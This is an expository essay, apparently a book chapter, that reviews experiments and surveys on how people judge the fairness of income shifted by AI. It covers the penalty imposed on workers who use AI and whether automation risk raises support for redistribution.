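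On average the students gave their partner only 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of the offers were zero, which is a good reason to use spectators instead. But the students did not seem to choose whichever idea of fairness paid them best. They kept 71 percent of the money when all three views of fairness called for an even split and 73 percent when the views disagreed, a difference small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring, though a few hundred kroner would tempt people much less than a fortune in AI shares.

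Vera's loss resembles a fall in her rate of return, and she had no more control over that rate than the students had over theirs. A liberal egalitarian would want to compensate her for some of the loss, while a libertarian would not.

### Luck that works through opportunity

In the simplest experiments, luck is easy to see, as in a coin toss. AI will more often affect people's chances of earning a high income, by making one person's skills more valuable than another's. Spectators seem to redistribute less income to offset this kind of luck, as Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) found in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*.

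In one experiment, 2,400 online workers spent five minutes turning three-letter words into number codes. They were then paired, and the winner of each pair got $5 while the loser got nothing. Spectators decided whether to redistribute the money. They were 1,170 Americans from a household survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and each made 12 decisions about how much of the $5 to move from the winner to the loser.

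For some spectators, there was a known chance that a coin toss had decided the winner. Otherwise the worker who had coded more words won. For the other spectators, each worker's score was the number of words they coded times a random multiplier between 1 and 4, and the higher score won. A worker who coded 10 words with a multiplier of 3 scored 30 and beat someone who coded 20 words with a multiplier of 1.2, who scored 24. Spectators saw only the odds of a coin toss or the two multipliers, not the number of words anyone had coded.

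In both versions, then, a spectator could not be sure that the winner had done better. People seem to be familiar with that problem, since *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* reports surveys in the United States and Norway in which people considered earnings an imperfect signal of performance. A meritocrat with such doubts should move more money than one who is certain. Preuss and colleagues express this as

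r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

where r is the share to give the loser, f is the share that the spectator thinks the worse performer should get, and π is the probability that the winner performed better. If f is 10 percent and there is a one in four chance that the better worker lost, the loser should get 30 percent.

Spectators moved 27.6 percent of the money on average when the luck came from a coin toss and 23.4 percent when it came from multipliers. The researchers had matched the two versions so that the better worker lost equally often in both. The gap was widest when the better worker had a 25 to 30 percent chance of losing, with spectators moving 34.5 percent in the coin version and 22.8 percent in the multiplier version.

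The gap between the two versions seems to arise mainly because spectators misjudged the odds. They moved money in proportion to the difference between the two multipliers. But most workers coded similar numbers of words, so even a small advantage often decided the result. With a difference of 0.5, the better worker lost about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers told spectators the odds, the gap shrank and remained statistically clear at only two of the 12 levels of luck tested. So most spectators probably underestimated how much unequal opportunities affected the result, rather than thinking them fairer than coin tosses.

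AI could easily create advantages of this kind. For example, two equally good translators might compete for a large contract, and the one who got access to a better model a month earlier might win it. An outsider would see a small head start and a large difference in income, and would probably give the winner too much credit. Support for redistribution would then rise by less than people's own views about merit imply. The experiment also suggests that telling people how often the better candidate loses could correct this, but that would be very hard in a labour market, where the multipliers are unknown, unlike in the experiment.

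Vera's situation may be closer to the one in an experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom (2022), in which luck determined who could work at all. According to Preuss and colleagues, spectators accepted more inequality in that case than when luck set the payments directly. Freyer and Guenther describe the amount redistributed as about midway between the amounts when luck set the payments and when effort did. People who lose their work to a machine might therefore get some, but not all, of the sympathy that people show to victims of plain bad luck.

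### Income from someone else's effort

If labour's share of income falls, more money will go to people who did not work for it. Freyer and Guenther studied a simple case, in which the money goes to a worker's friend. They recruited 43 workers in Germany and asked about half of them to name a real friend, who would receive the worker's earnings. Then 543 American spectators divided $10 either between the friends of two workers or between two workers who had earned the money for themselves.

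For a meritocrat, fairness to the workers can conflict with fairness to their friends. If one worker completed 10 tasks and the other 30, fairness to the workers means their friends should get $2.50 and $7.50. But neither friend did any work, so fairness to the friends means $5 each. Freyer and Guenther assume that a meritocrat puts a weight α on the workers' claims and 1 − α on the friends' claims, and chooses a division in between. With equal weights, the friends would get $3.75 and $6.25.

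The spectators put nearly all the weight on the workers. They removed about 8 percent of the inequality between friends, which in the example means moving 20 cents. This was only slightly more than the 5 percent they removed between workers who had earned the money themselves. The share varied little between rich and poor or left and right, and no group the researchers looked at removed more than 12 percent. Most of the 25 spectators who wrote about the dilemma argued that the friends had no claim of their own, so the workers' efforts should determine the split.

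This suggests that many people would accept a large inherited AI fortune if they thought whoever built it had earned it. The nephew who inherits transcription servers could defend his income by citing his aunt's work instead of his own. But Freyer and Guenther warn that they did not design the experiment to study inheritance, which involves much larger sums and lets the giver decide who gets what.

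The relationship between the giver and the receiver may also matter a lot. Freyer and Guenther report that when Cohen, Maltz and Ofek-Shanny (2022) used strangers instead of friends, the results were close to those for luck. Most shareholders of an AI company are strangers to the engineers who built its products. On this evidence, people may be more willing to accept the income of a founder's daughter than that of someone who happened to own an index fund that held the company's shares.

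Two meritocrats with the same principles could disagree about whether a company's AI profits are fair, depending on whose effort they think produced them. In Freyer and Guenther's model, a meritocrat divides the money equally if nobody made any effort. A meritocrat who thinks the machine did the work would therefore want to share the profits much more widely, while one who credits the engineers' work would leave the profits largely where they are.

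Owners usually put in money rather than just receiving a gift. In *On the relative deservingness of capital and labor*, Schneider, Valero and Weber (2026) asked spectators to divide the proceeds of a joint project between an investor who had put in money and a worker who had put in effort. They made the two contributions comparable in sacrifice and productivity, so that spectators would have no reason to favour one unless they thought work or investment was more deserving in itself.

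Spectators in a representative American sample slightly preferred income from work, giving the worker about 52 percent of the proceeds on average, 4 percentage points more than the investor. The preference was stronger in Switzerland, where the difference was 11.2 points. Most spectators favoured the worker (64 percent in the United States and 70 percent in Switzerland), but a large minority thought the investor deserved more.

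The preference for labour may also matter little if AI makes capital much more productive. Schneider and colleagues' spectators gave more to whichever side had contributed more or had the higher marginal product. People who reason like this might accept most of the change in the hypothetical town where automation raised capital's share of output from 40 to 70 percent. A 4-point preference for labour would offset little of it. But the investors in the experiment gave up about as much as the workers did, and many people might be less generous to an early shareholder who receives a hundred times what she put in.

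Even a clear preference for workers does not by itself determine how people vote. Around the time of the Swiss study, the country voted on whether to tax capital income above a threshold at one and a half times the rate for income from work. Spectators who gave more to the worker were more likely to say they had voted for the tax, but it failed. Schneider and colleagues found that voters also cared about how the tax would affect the economy and themselves.

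### Why complex work gets more credit

People also do not treat all work alike. In *Technological Change, Task Complexity, and Preferences for Redistribution*, Hope, Limberg and Weber (2023) compared how people treat high incomes from routine and complex tasks. King's College London's *Desire to tax high-earners diminishes if their work is perceived as 'complex'* (2024) describes their experiment, which involved more than 3,000 people in the United States. The researchers put workers into groups of five and gave $5 to one member of each group, chosen by chance or by performance on either a routine slider task or a set of complex problems. Spectators and the workers themselves could then tax the top earner and share the money among the rest.

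Spectators wanted a tax rate 5.3 percentage points lower when the top earner had done complex work than when the work was routine. On a $5 prize, that is about 27 cents. Workers whose own pay was at stake showed no significant difference between the two kinds of work.

The researchers think this helps explain why taxes on top incomes fell as computers spread, since well-paid jobs became more technical over the same period. In a follow-up study for the published version, *The ICT Revolution and Preferences for Taxing Top Earners*, they found that people do see high-earning jobs as more complex. But many other things changed in those decades, and an effect of five points on a $5 prize can explain only part of the tax decline.

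It is unclear why people give complex work this extra credit. Participants were more likely to attribute success at complex tasks to inherited intelligence, which nobody chooses. If people rewarded only what workers can control, they should have wanted to tax complex work more heavily, not less. Perhaps they agree with Mulligan that talent is not a matter of luck, or perhaps they reward difficulty itself. *Difficult Merits* (Drucker, 2025) offers some support for the second explanation. In an experiment with a tedious task, a significant share of participants compensated workers who had received a harder version. But they were making up for a disadvantage, which is different from rewarding someone for being clever.

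If AI takes over the complex part of a well-paid job, the person who still holds the job may lose this credit. A lawyer who mostly checks contracts drafted by software could look more like a routine worker, and people might be a little more willing to tax her. Other experiments address how much credit people give to workers who use AI. The engineers and executives who build AI systems could benefit from people's respect for complex work, because few jobs look more complex than theirs. If they earn a growing share of top incomes, that respect could protect those incomes even as machines take over complex work elsewhere.

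The finding gives no reason to expect people to favour shareholders, because owning shares is not complex work. But people may not separate a company's owners from the technology it sells, especially when the best-known owners also run the company.

### Learning how someone became rich

In experiments, researchers tell spectators where the money came from, but voters have to guess, and their guesses differ by politics. *Politics of Envy?* (2026), by Jasper Neerdaels, Lisa Blatz and Jan Crusius, examined those guesses in four studies with 4,171 people in the United States and Germany, to test whether people on the left support redistribution because they envy the rich or because they think the rich have not earned their money.

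In the main experiment of *Left-leaning support for redistribution stems from perceived unfairness rather than malicious envy* (Dolan, 2026), 794 American adults read about Alex, one of the richest people in a village. Some participants learned nothing about where the wealth came from, while others read that Alex had worked very hard and fully deserved it. Everyone then rated how deserving Alex was and whether the village should take some of the money to help poorer neighbours.

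When participants weren't told how Alex got the wealth, left-leaning ones tended to assume that Alex hadn't earned it, and they were more willing than others to redistribute it. Their support for redistribution fell to everyone else's level when they read that Alex had earned the wealth. In the surveys, too, doubts about meritocracy predicted support for redistribution, and envy added little or nothing beyond those doubts.

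The experiment's text told participants that Alex deserved the money, so it is not very surprising that they rated Alex as deserving. A description of Alex's working day would have been a better test, because participants would have had to decide for themselves whether Alex deserved the money. The money was also imaginary, and people may be more generous or more severe when it is real.

The researchers did not test the opposite case, in which people learn that a fortune did not come from hard work, though this is the most important case for AI. If beliefs about merit work the same way in both directions, news that machines had produced someone's wealth would change few minds on the left, where many people already doubt that the rich earned their money. It would have more effect on people who now assume the rich did earn it. By the same reasoning, stories about AI founders who sleep in the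 office could reduce support for redistribution on the left. Even if true, such stories may reveal little about how much of a founder's fortune came from long hours.

Rising inequality may also change people's beliefs, even if they don't learn about any particular fortune. Ehmes and Gangl (2025), in *The paradox of inequality that isn't*, used three decades of surveys from 39 rich democracies and found that when inequality rose within a country, belief in merit-based success fell moderately and views became more polarised. They did not find the "paradox of inequality" reported in some earlier research, in which people in more unequal countries believe more strongly that success follows merit. If AI widens income gaps in a similar way, more people will probably doubt that the rich earned what they have, but people may also disagree about it more sharply.

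## Credit and pay for people who work with AI

Many people will keep doing their work, but with AI. Suppose Vera wins back some clients by correcting the software's translation of each manual. A manual that used to take her a week now takes a day, and readers can't tell the difference. Someone who thinks pay should depend on effort has a reason to pay her less per manual, while someone who thinks it should depend on contribution must first decide how much of the manual is still her work.

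### Why workers who use AI get less

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid less to workers who used AI than to workers who did not. This AI penalty appeared across different tasks, kinds of employment and forms of payment, and it did not depend on participants thinking that the work was worse.

People who are paid less for a job because they used AI can still earn more per hour. Suppose a client pays a designer $50 for a poster that takes her two hours without AI, but only $35 for one that takes her an hour with it. She earns $25 an hour without AI and $35 an hour with it. People who think pay should depend on effort could therefore consider some cut fair, and might even think $35 generous.

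Kim and colleagues found the penalty in both real and hypothetical payments to gig workers, regardless of the timing of the payment. Someone who sets a fee in advance may be guessing what a designer would accept, but someone who decides on a payment after the work is finished doesn't need to guess.

According to the proposed explanation, people who learn that a worker used AI assume that she made less effort and had less agency, which here means being the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. They then give her less credit for the result, and they pay her less because they think she deserves less. Vera's client might reason that the software did the translating and that she only tidied it up.

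Effort is itself a basis for deserving pay. Agency is closer to a condition for a contribution to count as the worker's own, since nobody can deserve pay for a contribution that someone or something else made. A worker who spends a whole day pasting text into AI software and formatting the output puts in effort but exercises little agency. The same worker might exercise much more agency in the five minutes it takes to notice that an instruction in the draft would lead mechanics to cut the wrong cable.

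Participants' judgements of effort and agency helped explain how much they paid, which is some evidence for this path. It is weak on its own, because someone who has just offered a low fee may justify it by saying that the worker made little effort. Changing the worker's role is a better test. Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control over the core of the task avoided most of the penalty. Vera might therefore be paid more if she translated the difficult passages herself and left the parts lists to the software, even if the finished manual were the same.

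Vera would also have to tell her client. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that when workers disclose AI use without giving details, managers seem to assume that it reduced the workers' agency. A team at IBM has built a toolkit for recording what a chatbot generated and what a person checked. But a client who suspects that Vera did very little may not believe her account of what she did.

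The penalty also shrank when the worker's contract ruled out pay cuts. Such a contract changes what she is entitled to, but not how much of the work she did. People can apparently think that someone deserves less and still accept that she has a right to the full amount. This protects an employee with a fixed salary much better than a freelancer like Vera, who agrees on a new price for every manual.

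### Paying to reduce someone else's bonus

Clients who cut a fee keep the difference, so some participants may have been trying to save money rather than judging what a worker deserved. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people had to pay to reduce someone else's earnings, which removed this motive.

In the first part of the experiment, 143 people in the United Kingdom counted emojis, such as frogs hidden among broccoli, in five crowded grids. They earned a bonus of 20 pence for each correct count, up to £1. A few workers had no access to AI. The others could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini model. The researchers had already checked that these answers were correct. They recorded how often some of these workers used the button, and the rest reported their own use.

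In the second part, another 491 people looked at the same grids, so they knew how tedious the task was. Each had 40 pence to keep or spend on destroying a worker's £1 bonus. Every penny spent destroyed 5 pence, so 20 pence wiped out the whole bonus. Nobody received the destroyed money. All the workers they judged had perfect scores, so differences in results could not explain their choices. They made 13 decisions, covering each possible level of AI use, and the researchers carried out one at random.

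On average, participants destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of workers without access to AI. Some people will destroy a stranger's money without any obvious reason, so this figure serves as a baseline. The amount rose steadily with AI use:

| Tasks solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when researchers recorded AI use | Bonus destroyed when workers reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
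| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants varied widely around the averages. When the researchers had recorded someone using AI on every task, half the participants destroyed no more than 20 percent of that person's bonus, while others destroyed all of it. Participants who rated AI users as lazier tended to destroy more of the AI users' money, though they may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

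The workers had broken no rule, since the researchers had offered them the button, but participants seem to have thought that using a permitted shortcut made the bonus less deserved. Spectators in other experiments also generally prefer to reward effort. A spectator who moves $3 from one worker to another may want to help the second worker, but participants who destroyed a bonus went further, because nobody else received the money.

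Workers who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than those recorded as not using it. Niszczota and Grützner interpret this as distrust, and describe a double bind in which people punish workers who use AI and also suspect those who say they didn't. However, the suspicion cost a worker less than 2 pence of a £1 bonus, and the loss was not clearly larger than for workers who had no access to AI. Workers who admitted using AI for every task lost 32 pence. The design may also have encouraged suspicion, because participants saw each claim of non-use alongside reports from people who admitted using AI.

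Regular users of AI also destroyed more money the more a worker relied on the software, but the increase was smaller than among other people. Knowing more about language models or being keen on technology made no detectable difference. This suggests that explaining how AI works would do little to change people's response. Using AI might do more, although people who disapprove of it may also be less likely to use it.

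The task probably made the response stronger than it would be in most jobs. Nobody needed to know how many frogs were in the grid, so effort was almost the only thing the bonus could reward. But a mechanic who needs a manual benefits from it regardless of how Vera produced it.

The amounts were also tiny. Destroying 36 pence cost a participant about 7 pence, and only one decision in 13 counted. Many people who would spend 7 pence to express disapproval would not spend £700. But a manager who denies a raise to an employee who used AI usually pays nothing to do so and may save the company money.

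### Looking lazy or unsure

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. The experiments found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way.

In one experiment described by Dolan (2025) in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. If participants were only discounting work the employee hadn't done, a colleague's help should have lowered the ratings just as much. They may have assumed that working with a colleague takes effort, or simply disapproved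 of using AI.

In a 2025 study in *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower, and the reduction was larger for women and older workers. If credit for AI-assisted work depends on who did it, the penalty could widen pay gaps unrelated to effort.

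Workers may respond by using AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They earned $10 for sorting images with the help of AI recommendations, and the best could win a second session at double the pay. A human resources specialist would help choose who got the second session. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only how many answers they got right, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI.

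Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases. Those who knew that the specialist would see their reliance on AI switched in 26.2 percent, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 percent rather than 79.1. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. Their wish to avoid looking dependent on AI reduced their chance of getting a better-paid job.

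The workers seem to have feared looking as if they lacked agency more than looking lazy. After the task, they chose whether their public feedback should emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. An employer could reasonably wonder whether it needs someone who always accepts the machine's answer, even if she has worked hard.

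Almog then asked some returning workers to evaluate others. These evaluators' pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner would be on the same task with the same kind of help, so they had no financial reason to object to AI. They still penalized three extra uses of an AI recommendation slightly more than one wrong answer. The workers' fears were therefore realistic, at least about being judged by people like themselves. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not help.

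The experiment is stronger evidence than a hypothetical fee because its participants were workers who wanted a real job. But it measures how people behave when they expect to be judged badly, not how much pay they lose for using AI.

### What markets do with these judgements

An employer who thinks AI users deserve less still has to compete for them. If software lets a designer produce twice as many usable designs and her employer cuts her pay, another firm can profit by hiring her. But competition protects her only if the software makes her more valuable. If anyone with a subscription can produce the same designs, her wage may fall as the transcriber's did, even if her clients admire her.

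Wage data can't easily show whether people are imposing an AI penalty, because higher productivity could offset it. Ivanova (2025), in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds 'no significant impact'*, reports that researchers found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. This suggests that early users were not losing large parts of their wages, but it doesn't rule out a penalty. The finding also dates from a time when chatbots were much less capable.

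Judgements about credit can more easily affect payments set at someone's discretion, such as bonuses, raises and freelance fees. The Next Web describes how Aubrey spent more than a year speeding up an expensive step in medical manufacturing. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built the whole thing in a minute with AI, and her next annual review was lukewarm. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, and the manager might have undervalued her without AI. But it illustrates how workers could lose income without anyone cutting their wages. Aubrey may get a smaller raise or miss a promotion, and never learn how much of that was due to the software.

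Using AI can also help a worker's reputation. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites research in which experienced workers presented their use of AI as a sign of sophistication or efficiency. A client who wants a manual by tomorrow may prefer a translator who can use AI to deliver it on time. Participants who read about a worker in an experiment have no deadline and lose nothing if the worker chooses to work for someone else.

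### Once everyone uses AI

Regular users' milder response suggests that the penalty could fade as AI spreads. Similarly, when Reif and colleagues asked participants to choose between job candidates, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users leaned towards candidates who used it every day. In another experiment, the disadvantage of using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

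Two studies from 2026 looked at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, and they reached different results. One of them, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), examined professional code reviewers, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to generate code. Knowing that a colleague had used AI did not measurably lower the ratings they gave. In earlier research by Gai and colleagues, reviewers who had adopted AI also showed no bias against it, but only 41 percent had done so.

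By contrast, the software company Atlassian found that office workers judged colleagues harshly for using AI, even though 94 percent of those in its accompanying survey used it at work. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 US workers evaluated the same email summarising a business proposal. When a note said the colleague who sent it had used AI, they rated the colleague as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project. The judgement of laziness almost disappeared among participants who said their teams celebrated AI use.

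Widespread use alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from thinking less of a colleague who admits using AI, perhaps because people who use it every day know how little effort it sometimes takes. Programmers may have had more time to agree on what counts as good work with AI, such as checking the code and being able to fix it. Readers also learn something about a person from their email, and may expect that person to have written it. Neither study measured pay, and Atlassian did not assign people to teams with different attitudes, so those teams may differ in other ways.

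The penalty for using AI could disappear without pay for AI-assisted work recovering, because the penalty is the difference in pay between people who use AI and people who don't. Once every designer uses it, clients have no non-users to compare them with, and the difference would disappear whether they all earned $50 for a poster or all earned $35. Accountants aren't usually paid less than their peers for using a spreadsheet, but clients don't pay them as if they had added up every column by hand.

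Workers disagree about which outcome is more likely. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), an interview study, one IT worker expected pay to stay the same because using AI would become normal. Another thought that a company paying for both a person and a machine would take the cost of the machine out of the person's wages, which could happen even if no one believed the person deserved less.

People might also begin to compare how well their colleagues use AI. Wang (2026), in *Inspired or entitled*, argues that as AI use becomes ordinary, observers learn less from whether someone uses it, and the quality of the results matters more. In an experiment with 240 employees and a field study of 360 employee-supervisor pairs, people whose work depended on a colleague who succeeded with AI tended to ask how the colleague did it. People who worked independently were more likely to feel that they deserved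 similar rewards. Differences in skill with AI could then become a new reason for unequal pay, one that seems more merit-based than differences in hours worked.

### From users to owners

These experiments measure judgements about people who use AI, not people who own it. This matters because someone else keeps the money a worker loses. A client who pays the designer $35 instead of $50 keeps the other $15, whether or not the client deserves it. If an employer cuts Vera's pay because the software did most of the work, the savings may go to shareholders who did none of the work.

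That is hard to defend if the same standard applies to everyone. A shareholder who has never opened a manual contributed less effort and agency to the translation than Vera did, even if she corrected only a few sentences. By that standard, the shareholder has an even weaker claim than Vera to the money she lost.

But people may judge owners by a different standard. American spectators, for example, only slightly preferred income from work to income from investment. People may credit shareholders for taking a risk but see using AI as a shortcut. They may also give the credit that Vera loses to the engineers who built the software, which could make an AI company's profits seem more deserved.

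A direct test would have spectators divide the price of a translated manual among the translator, her employer and the software's owner, and vary how much of the translation the software did. If people care consistently about effort and agency, the translator's portion should fall as the software does more, but the money she loses should not go to an owner who only holds stock.

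## Whether automation makes people want more redistribution

Suppose a pollster asks Vera and Joan whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income, and both say yes. The pollster records the same answer from both, but their reasons differ. Vera has lost most of her clients and would like some help. Joan's job is safe, but she thinks it is wrong that a good translator can lose her living because of something engineers built.

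People may want redistribution as insurance, because they have lost income or fear losing it. This motive doesn't require an opinion about who deserves what. Others may want redistribution out of fairness, because they think the incomes that result from automation are undeserved. If insurance matters most, support for redistribution should rise with people's own risk, whether the threat is software or a foreign competitor. But people with safe jobs should also change their minds if fairness matters most, and support should depend on how the income gap came about.

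Automation could make people want more redistribution because they feel less secure or because they think incomes are unfair. Only the fairness motive would show that AI is changing beliefs about who deserves income, but the same event can trigger both. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) proposes that graduates whose job prospects suffer because of AI will feel less secure and also feel that the promise of meritocracy has been broken. If those graduates then ask for higher taxes, we can't tell from that alone which feeling led them to do so.

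### Redistribution as insurance

In the Meltzer-Richard model, the simplest economic theory of redistribution, people's support for redistribution depends only on current incomes. Suppose the government taxes all income at 10 percent and pays the money out equally. If the average income is $60,000, everyone receives $6,000. When Vera earned $70,000, she would have paid $7,000 and lost $1,000 overall, so she had a reason to vote against the tax.

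Her reasoning changes if she knows that she might soon earn only $15,000. She would then pay $1,500 and gain $4,500. Let y be her present income, z her income if she loses her clients, p the probability of losing them and m the average income. The tax benefits her on average if

(1 − p)y + pz < m

which for Vera means a probability above about 18 percent. She might want the tax at a much lower probability, because an extra dollar is worth more to her when she is poor.

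Risk matters less to someone who already earns little. An office clerk on $30,000 gains $3,000 from the tax, and would gain $4,500 if he lost his job and his income also fell to $15,000. That is a change of $1,500, compared with $5,500 for Vera if she lost her clients.

Thewissen and Rueda (2016), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, built their theory on this logic. They argued that people in jobs that computers can take over should want more redistribution, and that the effect should be stronger for people with higher incomes, who have more to lose. They tested the theory with surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. To measure each occupation's risk, they used an index of how routine its tasks are:

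routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

Routine work here means work that someone can break down into step-by-step rules. Difficult work that takes long training, such as bookkeeping, can still be routine. The index doesn't measure the risk that a job will move abroad. A company can send architecture work to another country but could not easily automate it, whereas it could easily automate a security guard's work but not send it abroad.

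People in more routine occupations wanted more redistribution, and vulnerability to automation mattered more than other occupational risks that earlier research emphasised. These are correlations, though, and people don't end up in routine jobs at random. Someone who values security might choose a steady office job and also vote for a generous welfare state.

The index is also based on an older kind of automation. Translating a manual takes judgement, so it should have been rated fairly safe, and going by that rating, Vera had little reason to want insurance until shortly before she needed it.

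Most later studies of this kind agree with Thewissen and Rueda. *Rage Against the Machine?*, a review by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), found that a majority of studies link technological risk to more support for redistribution or unemployment benefits, although some find no link. The evidence that risk increases support for retraining is much weaker. But the review also found that the relationship largely disappears in experiments, where researchers change what people know about the risk and then see whether their politics change.

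### What workers do with news about their risk

The main experiments of this kind predate capable AI agents, and some predate ChatGPT, so they show how people reacted to a threat that was still mostly a prediction.

The clearest effect appears in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023), a survey of 4,284 people in the US labour force. Respondents estimated their chance of losing a job, or failing to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average estimate was 35 percent. Among the top tenth of earners, workers under 40 put the risk at nearly 50 percent, while older workers put it at less than 30 percent.

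Workers who were more afraid of losing their jobs to automation tended to want higher taxes. Among workers who received no further information, those who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain they would lose their jobs wanted about a third. But being bad at adapting might make workers both fear automation and want a larger welfare state. Golin and Rauh therefore gave a random selection of workers a figure for the risk in their own occupation and compared it with each worker's own estimate.

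A worker who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above her own estimate wanted a tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a basic income more than twice as large. Workers who received good news changed their preferences much less. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

Four points is far less than the gap between workers with no fear of losing their jobs to automation and those certain they will, so fear itself probably explains only part of that gap. Four points is also the effect of seeing a figure 50 points above one's own estimate, which is possible only if the figure is at least 50 percent. Average fear in the occupations Golin and Rauh single out ranged from less than a quarter to nearly a half, so few workers can have been that surprised. The figures were averages of what other workers in the same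 occupation had feared in 2020, not forecasts, though Golin and Rauh attributed them to expert economists for some participants and to people in similar jobs for others. The version attributed to similar workers had a somewhat larger effect on support for redistribution.

Information about automation's effects on the whole economy seems to have less influence on policy preferences. Golin and Rauh describe an experiment by Ladreit (2022) in which such information changed people's expectations for workers in general, but not for their own occupations. Their policy preferences didn't change either. The insurance motive can explain this, because participants' expectations about their own occupations hadn't changed. The result is harder to explain by the fairness motive, because people who thought job losses to machines were unfair should have wanted more done about them after learning of them.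 Perhaps participants didn't think the losses were unfair, or perhaps a few sentences about the economy were too abstract to make them think about fairness.

Other results are harder to reconcile with insurance. Haslberger and colleagues report that Zhang (2022) told people about automation risks, sometimes for their own jobs, and changed their beliefs about the risks but not their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh also gave workers information about their own jobs, and it did change how much redistribution they wanted. The results may differ because Golin and Rauh compared each figure with the worker's own estimate, and telling someone what she already believes should not change her mind.

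An average can also hide opposite shifts in people's views. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and about 90 percent expected it to affect some groups more than others. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that robots had not reduced total employment, citing a study of several countries. They told another that robots had reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. This second message had little effect, presumably because nearly everyone already believed something like it.

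The reassuring news reduced concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small amount. (If concern follows a bell curve, someone in the middle would move to about the 44th percentile.) After the news, people who were already optimistic about technology wanted less government intervention, while those with neutral views wanted somewhat more. Pessimists didn't change what they wanted, even though their concern fell the most.

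The pessimists' reaction suggests that expecting mass unemployment was not why they wanted government help. They may have disliked the direction of the economy for other reasons and seen automation as one more example. Arntz and colleagues found that people on the left in the United States worried more than people on the right about both unemployment and inequality from automation, even when comparing people in similar jobs. People's politics may therefore shape their expectations about automation, as well as being shaped by them.

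### AI and the insurance motive

The evidence so far doesn't show that AI strengthens the insurance motive for redistribution, though in theory it should, because AI threatens well-paid people who have a lot to lose.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, in which people who read about technological risks wanted to slow the technology down rather than compensate the workers it displaced.

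Workers who feel threatened by automation may want the government to act without wanting more redistribution. If Vera, a translator, had seen a machine translate a lift manual a year before she lost her clients, she might have asked for a law requiring human translators before she asked for a cheque. That would be reasonable, because the law would let her keep her trade, while redistribution would replace only some of the money. Asking for the law may also seem less like asking for charity.

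In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) found that people in Western Europe whose occupations are more exposed to AI showed less support for redistribution and left-wing parties, and more support for the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that they expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. In the formula above, they expect y to rise by more than p does. Lall's result is the opposite of what Thewissen and Rueda found for routine work, but both are consistent with people voting according to the income they expect. By the same reasoning, exposed workers should become more supportive of redistribution if they start losing pay.

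In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that 24 percent of British workers expected to lose from AI and 10 percent expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree, though they disagreed about immigration and about spending on education and training.

The question is difficult partly because people who expect a machine to take their job do not always expect to be worse off. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. Some of those who expected AI to replace their own job also expected it to improve the availability of work in their industry. Around half of those who mainly valued purpose, community or status in a job held both expectations, compared with 23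 percent of those who worked mainly for the money.

Jacobs also asked 1,498 of the British workers about redistribution. Among those who mainly valued community at work, people who thought AI was more likely to take their job supported redistribution slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected risk. The relationship was close to zero among people who worked mainly for the money, although the insurance theory should fit them best. This group already favoured redistribution more than the others did.

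When Jacobs asked instead about harm to jobs across a worker's industry, people in paid work who expected more harm did want more redistribution. They were also more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged", which sounds more like a complaint about fairness than a wish for insurance. These are correlations in one survey, and Jacobs points out that people who already distrust the system may be quicker to see AI as a threat.

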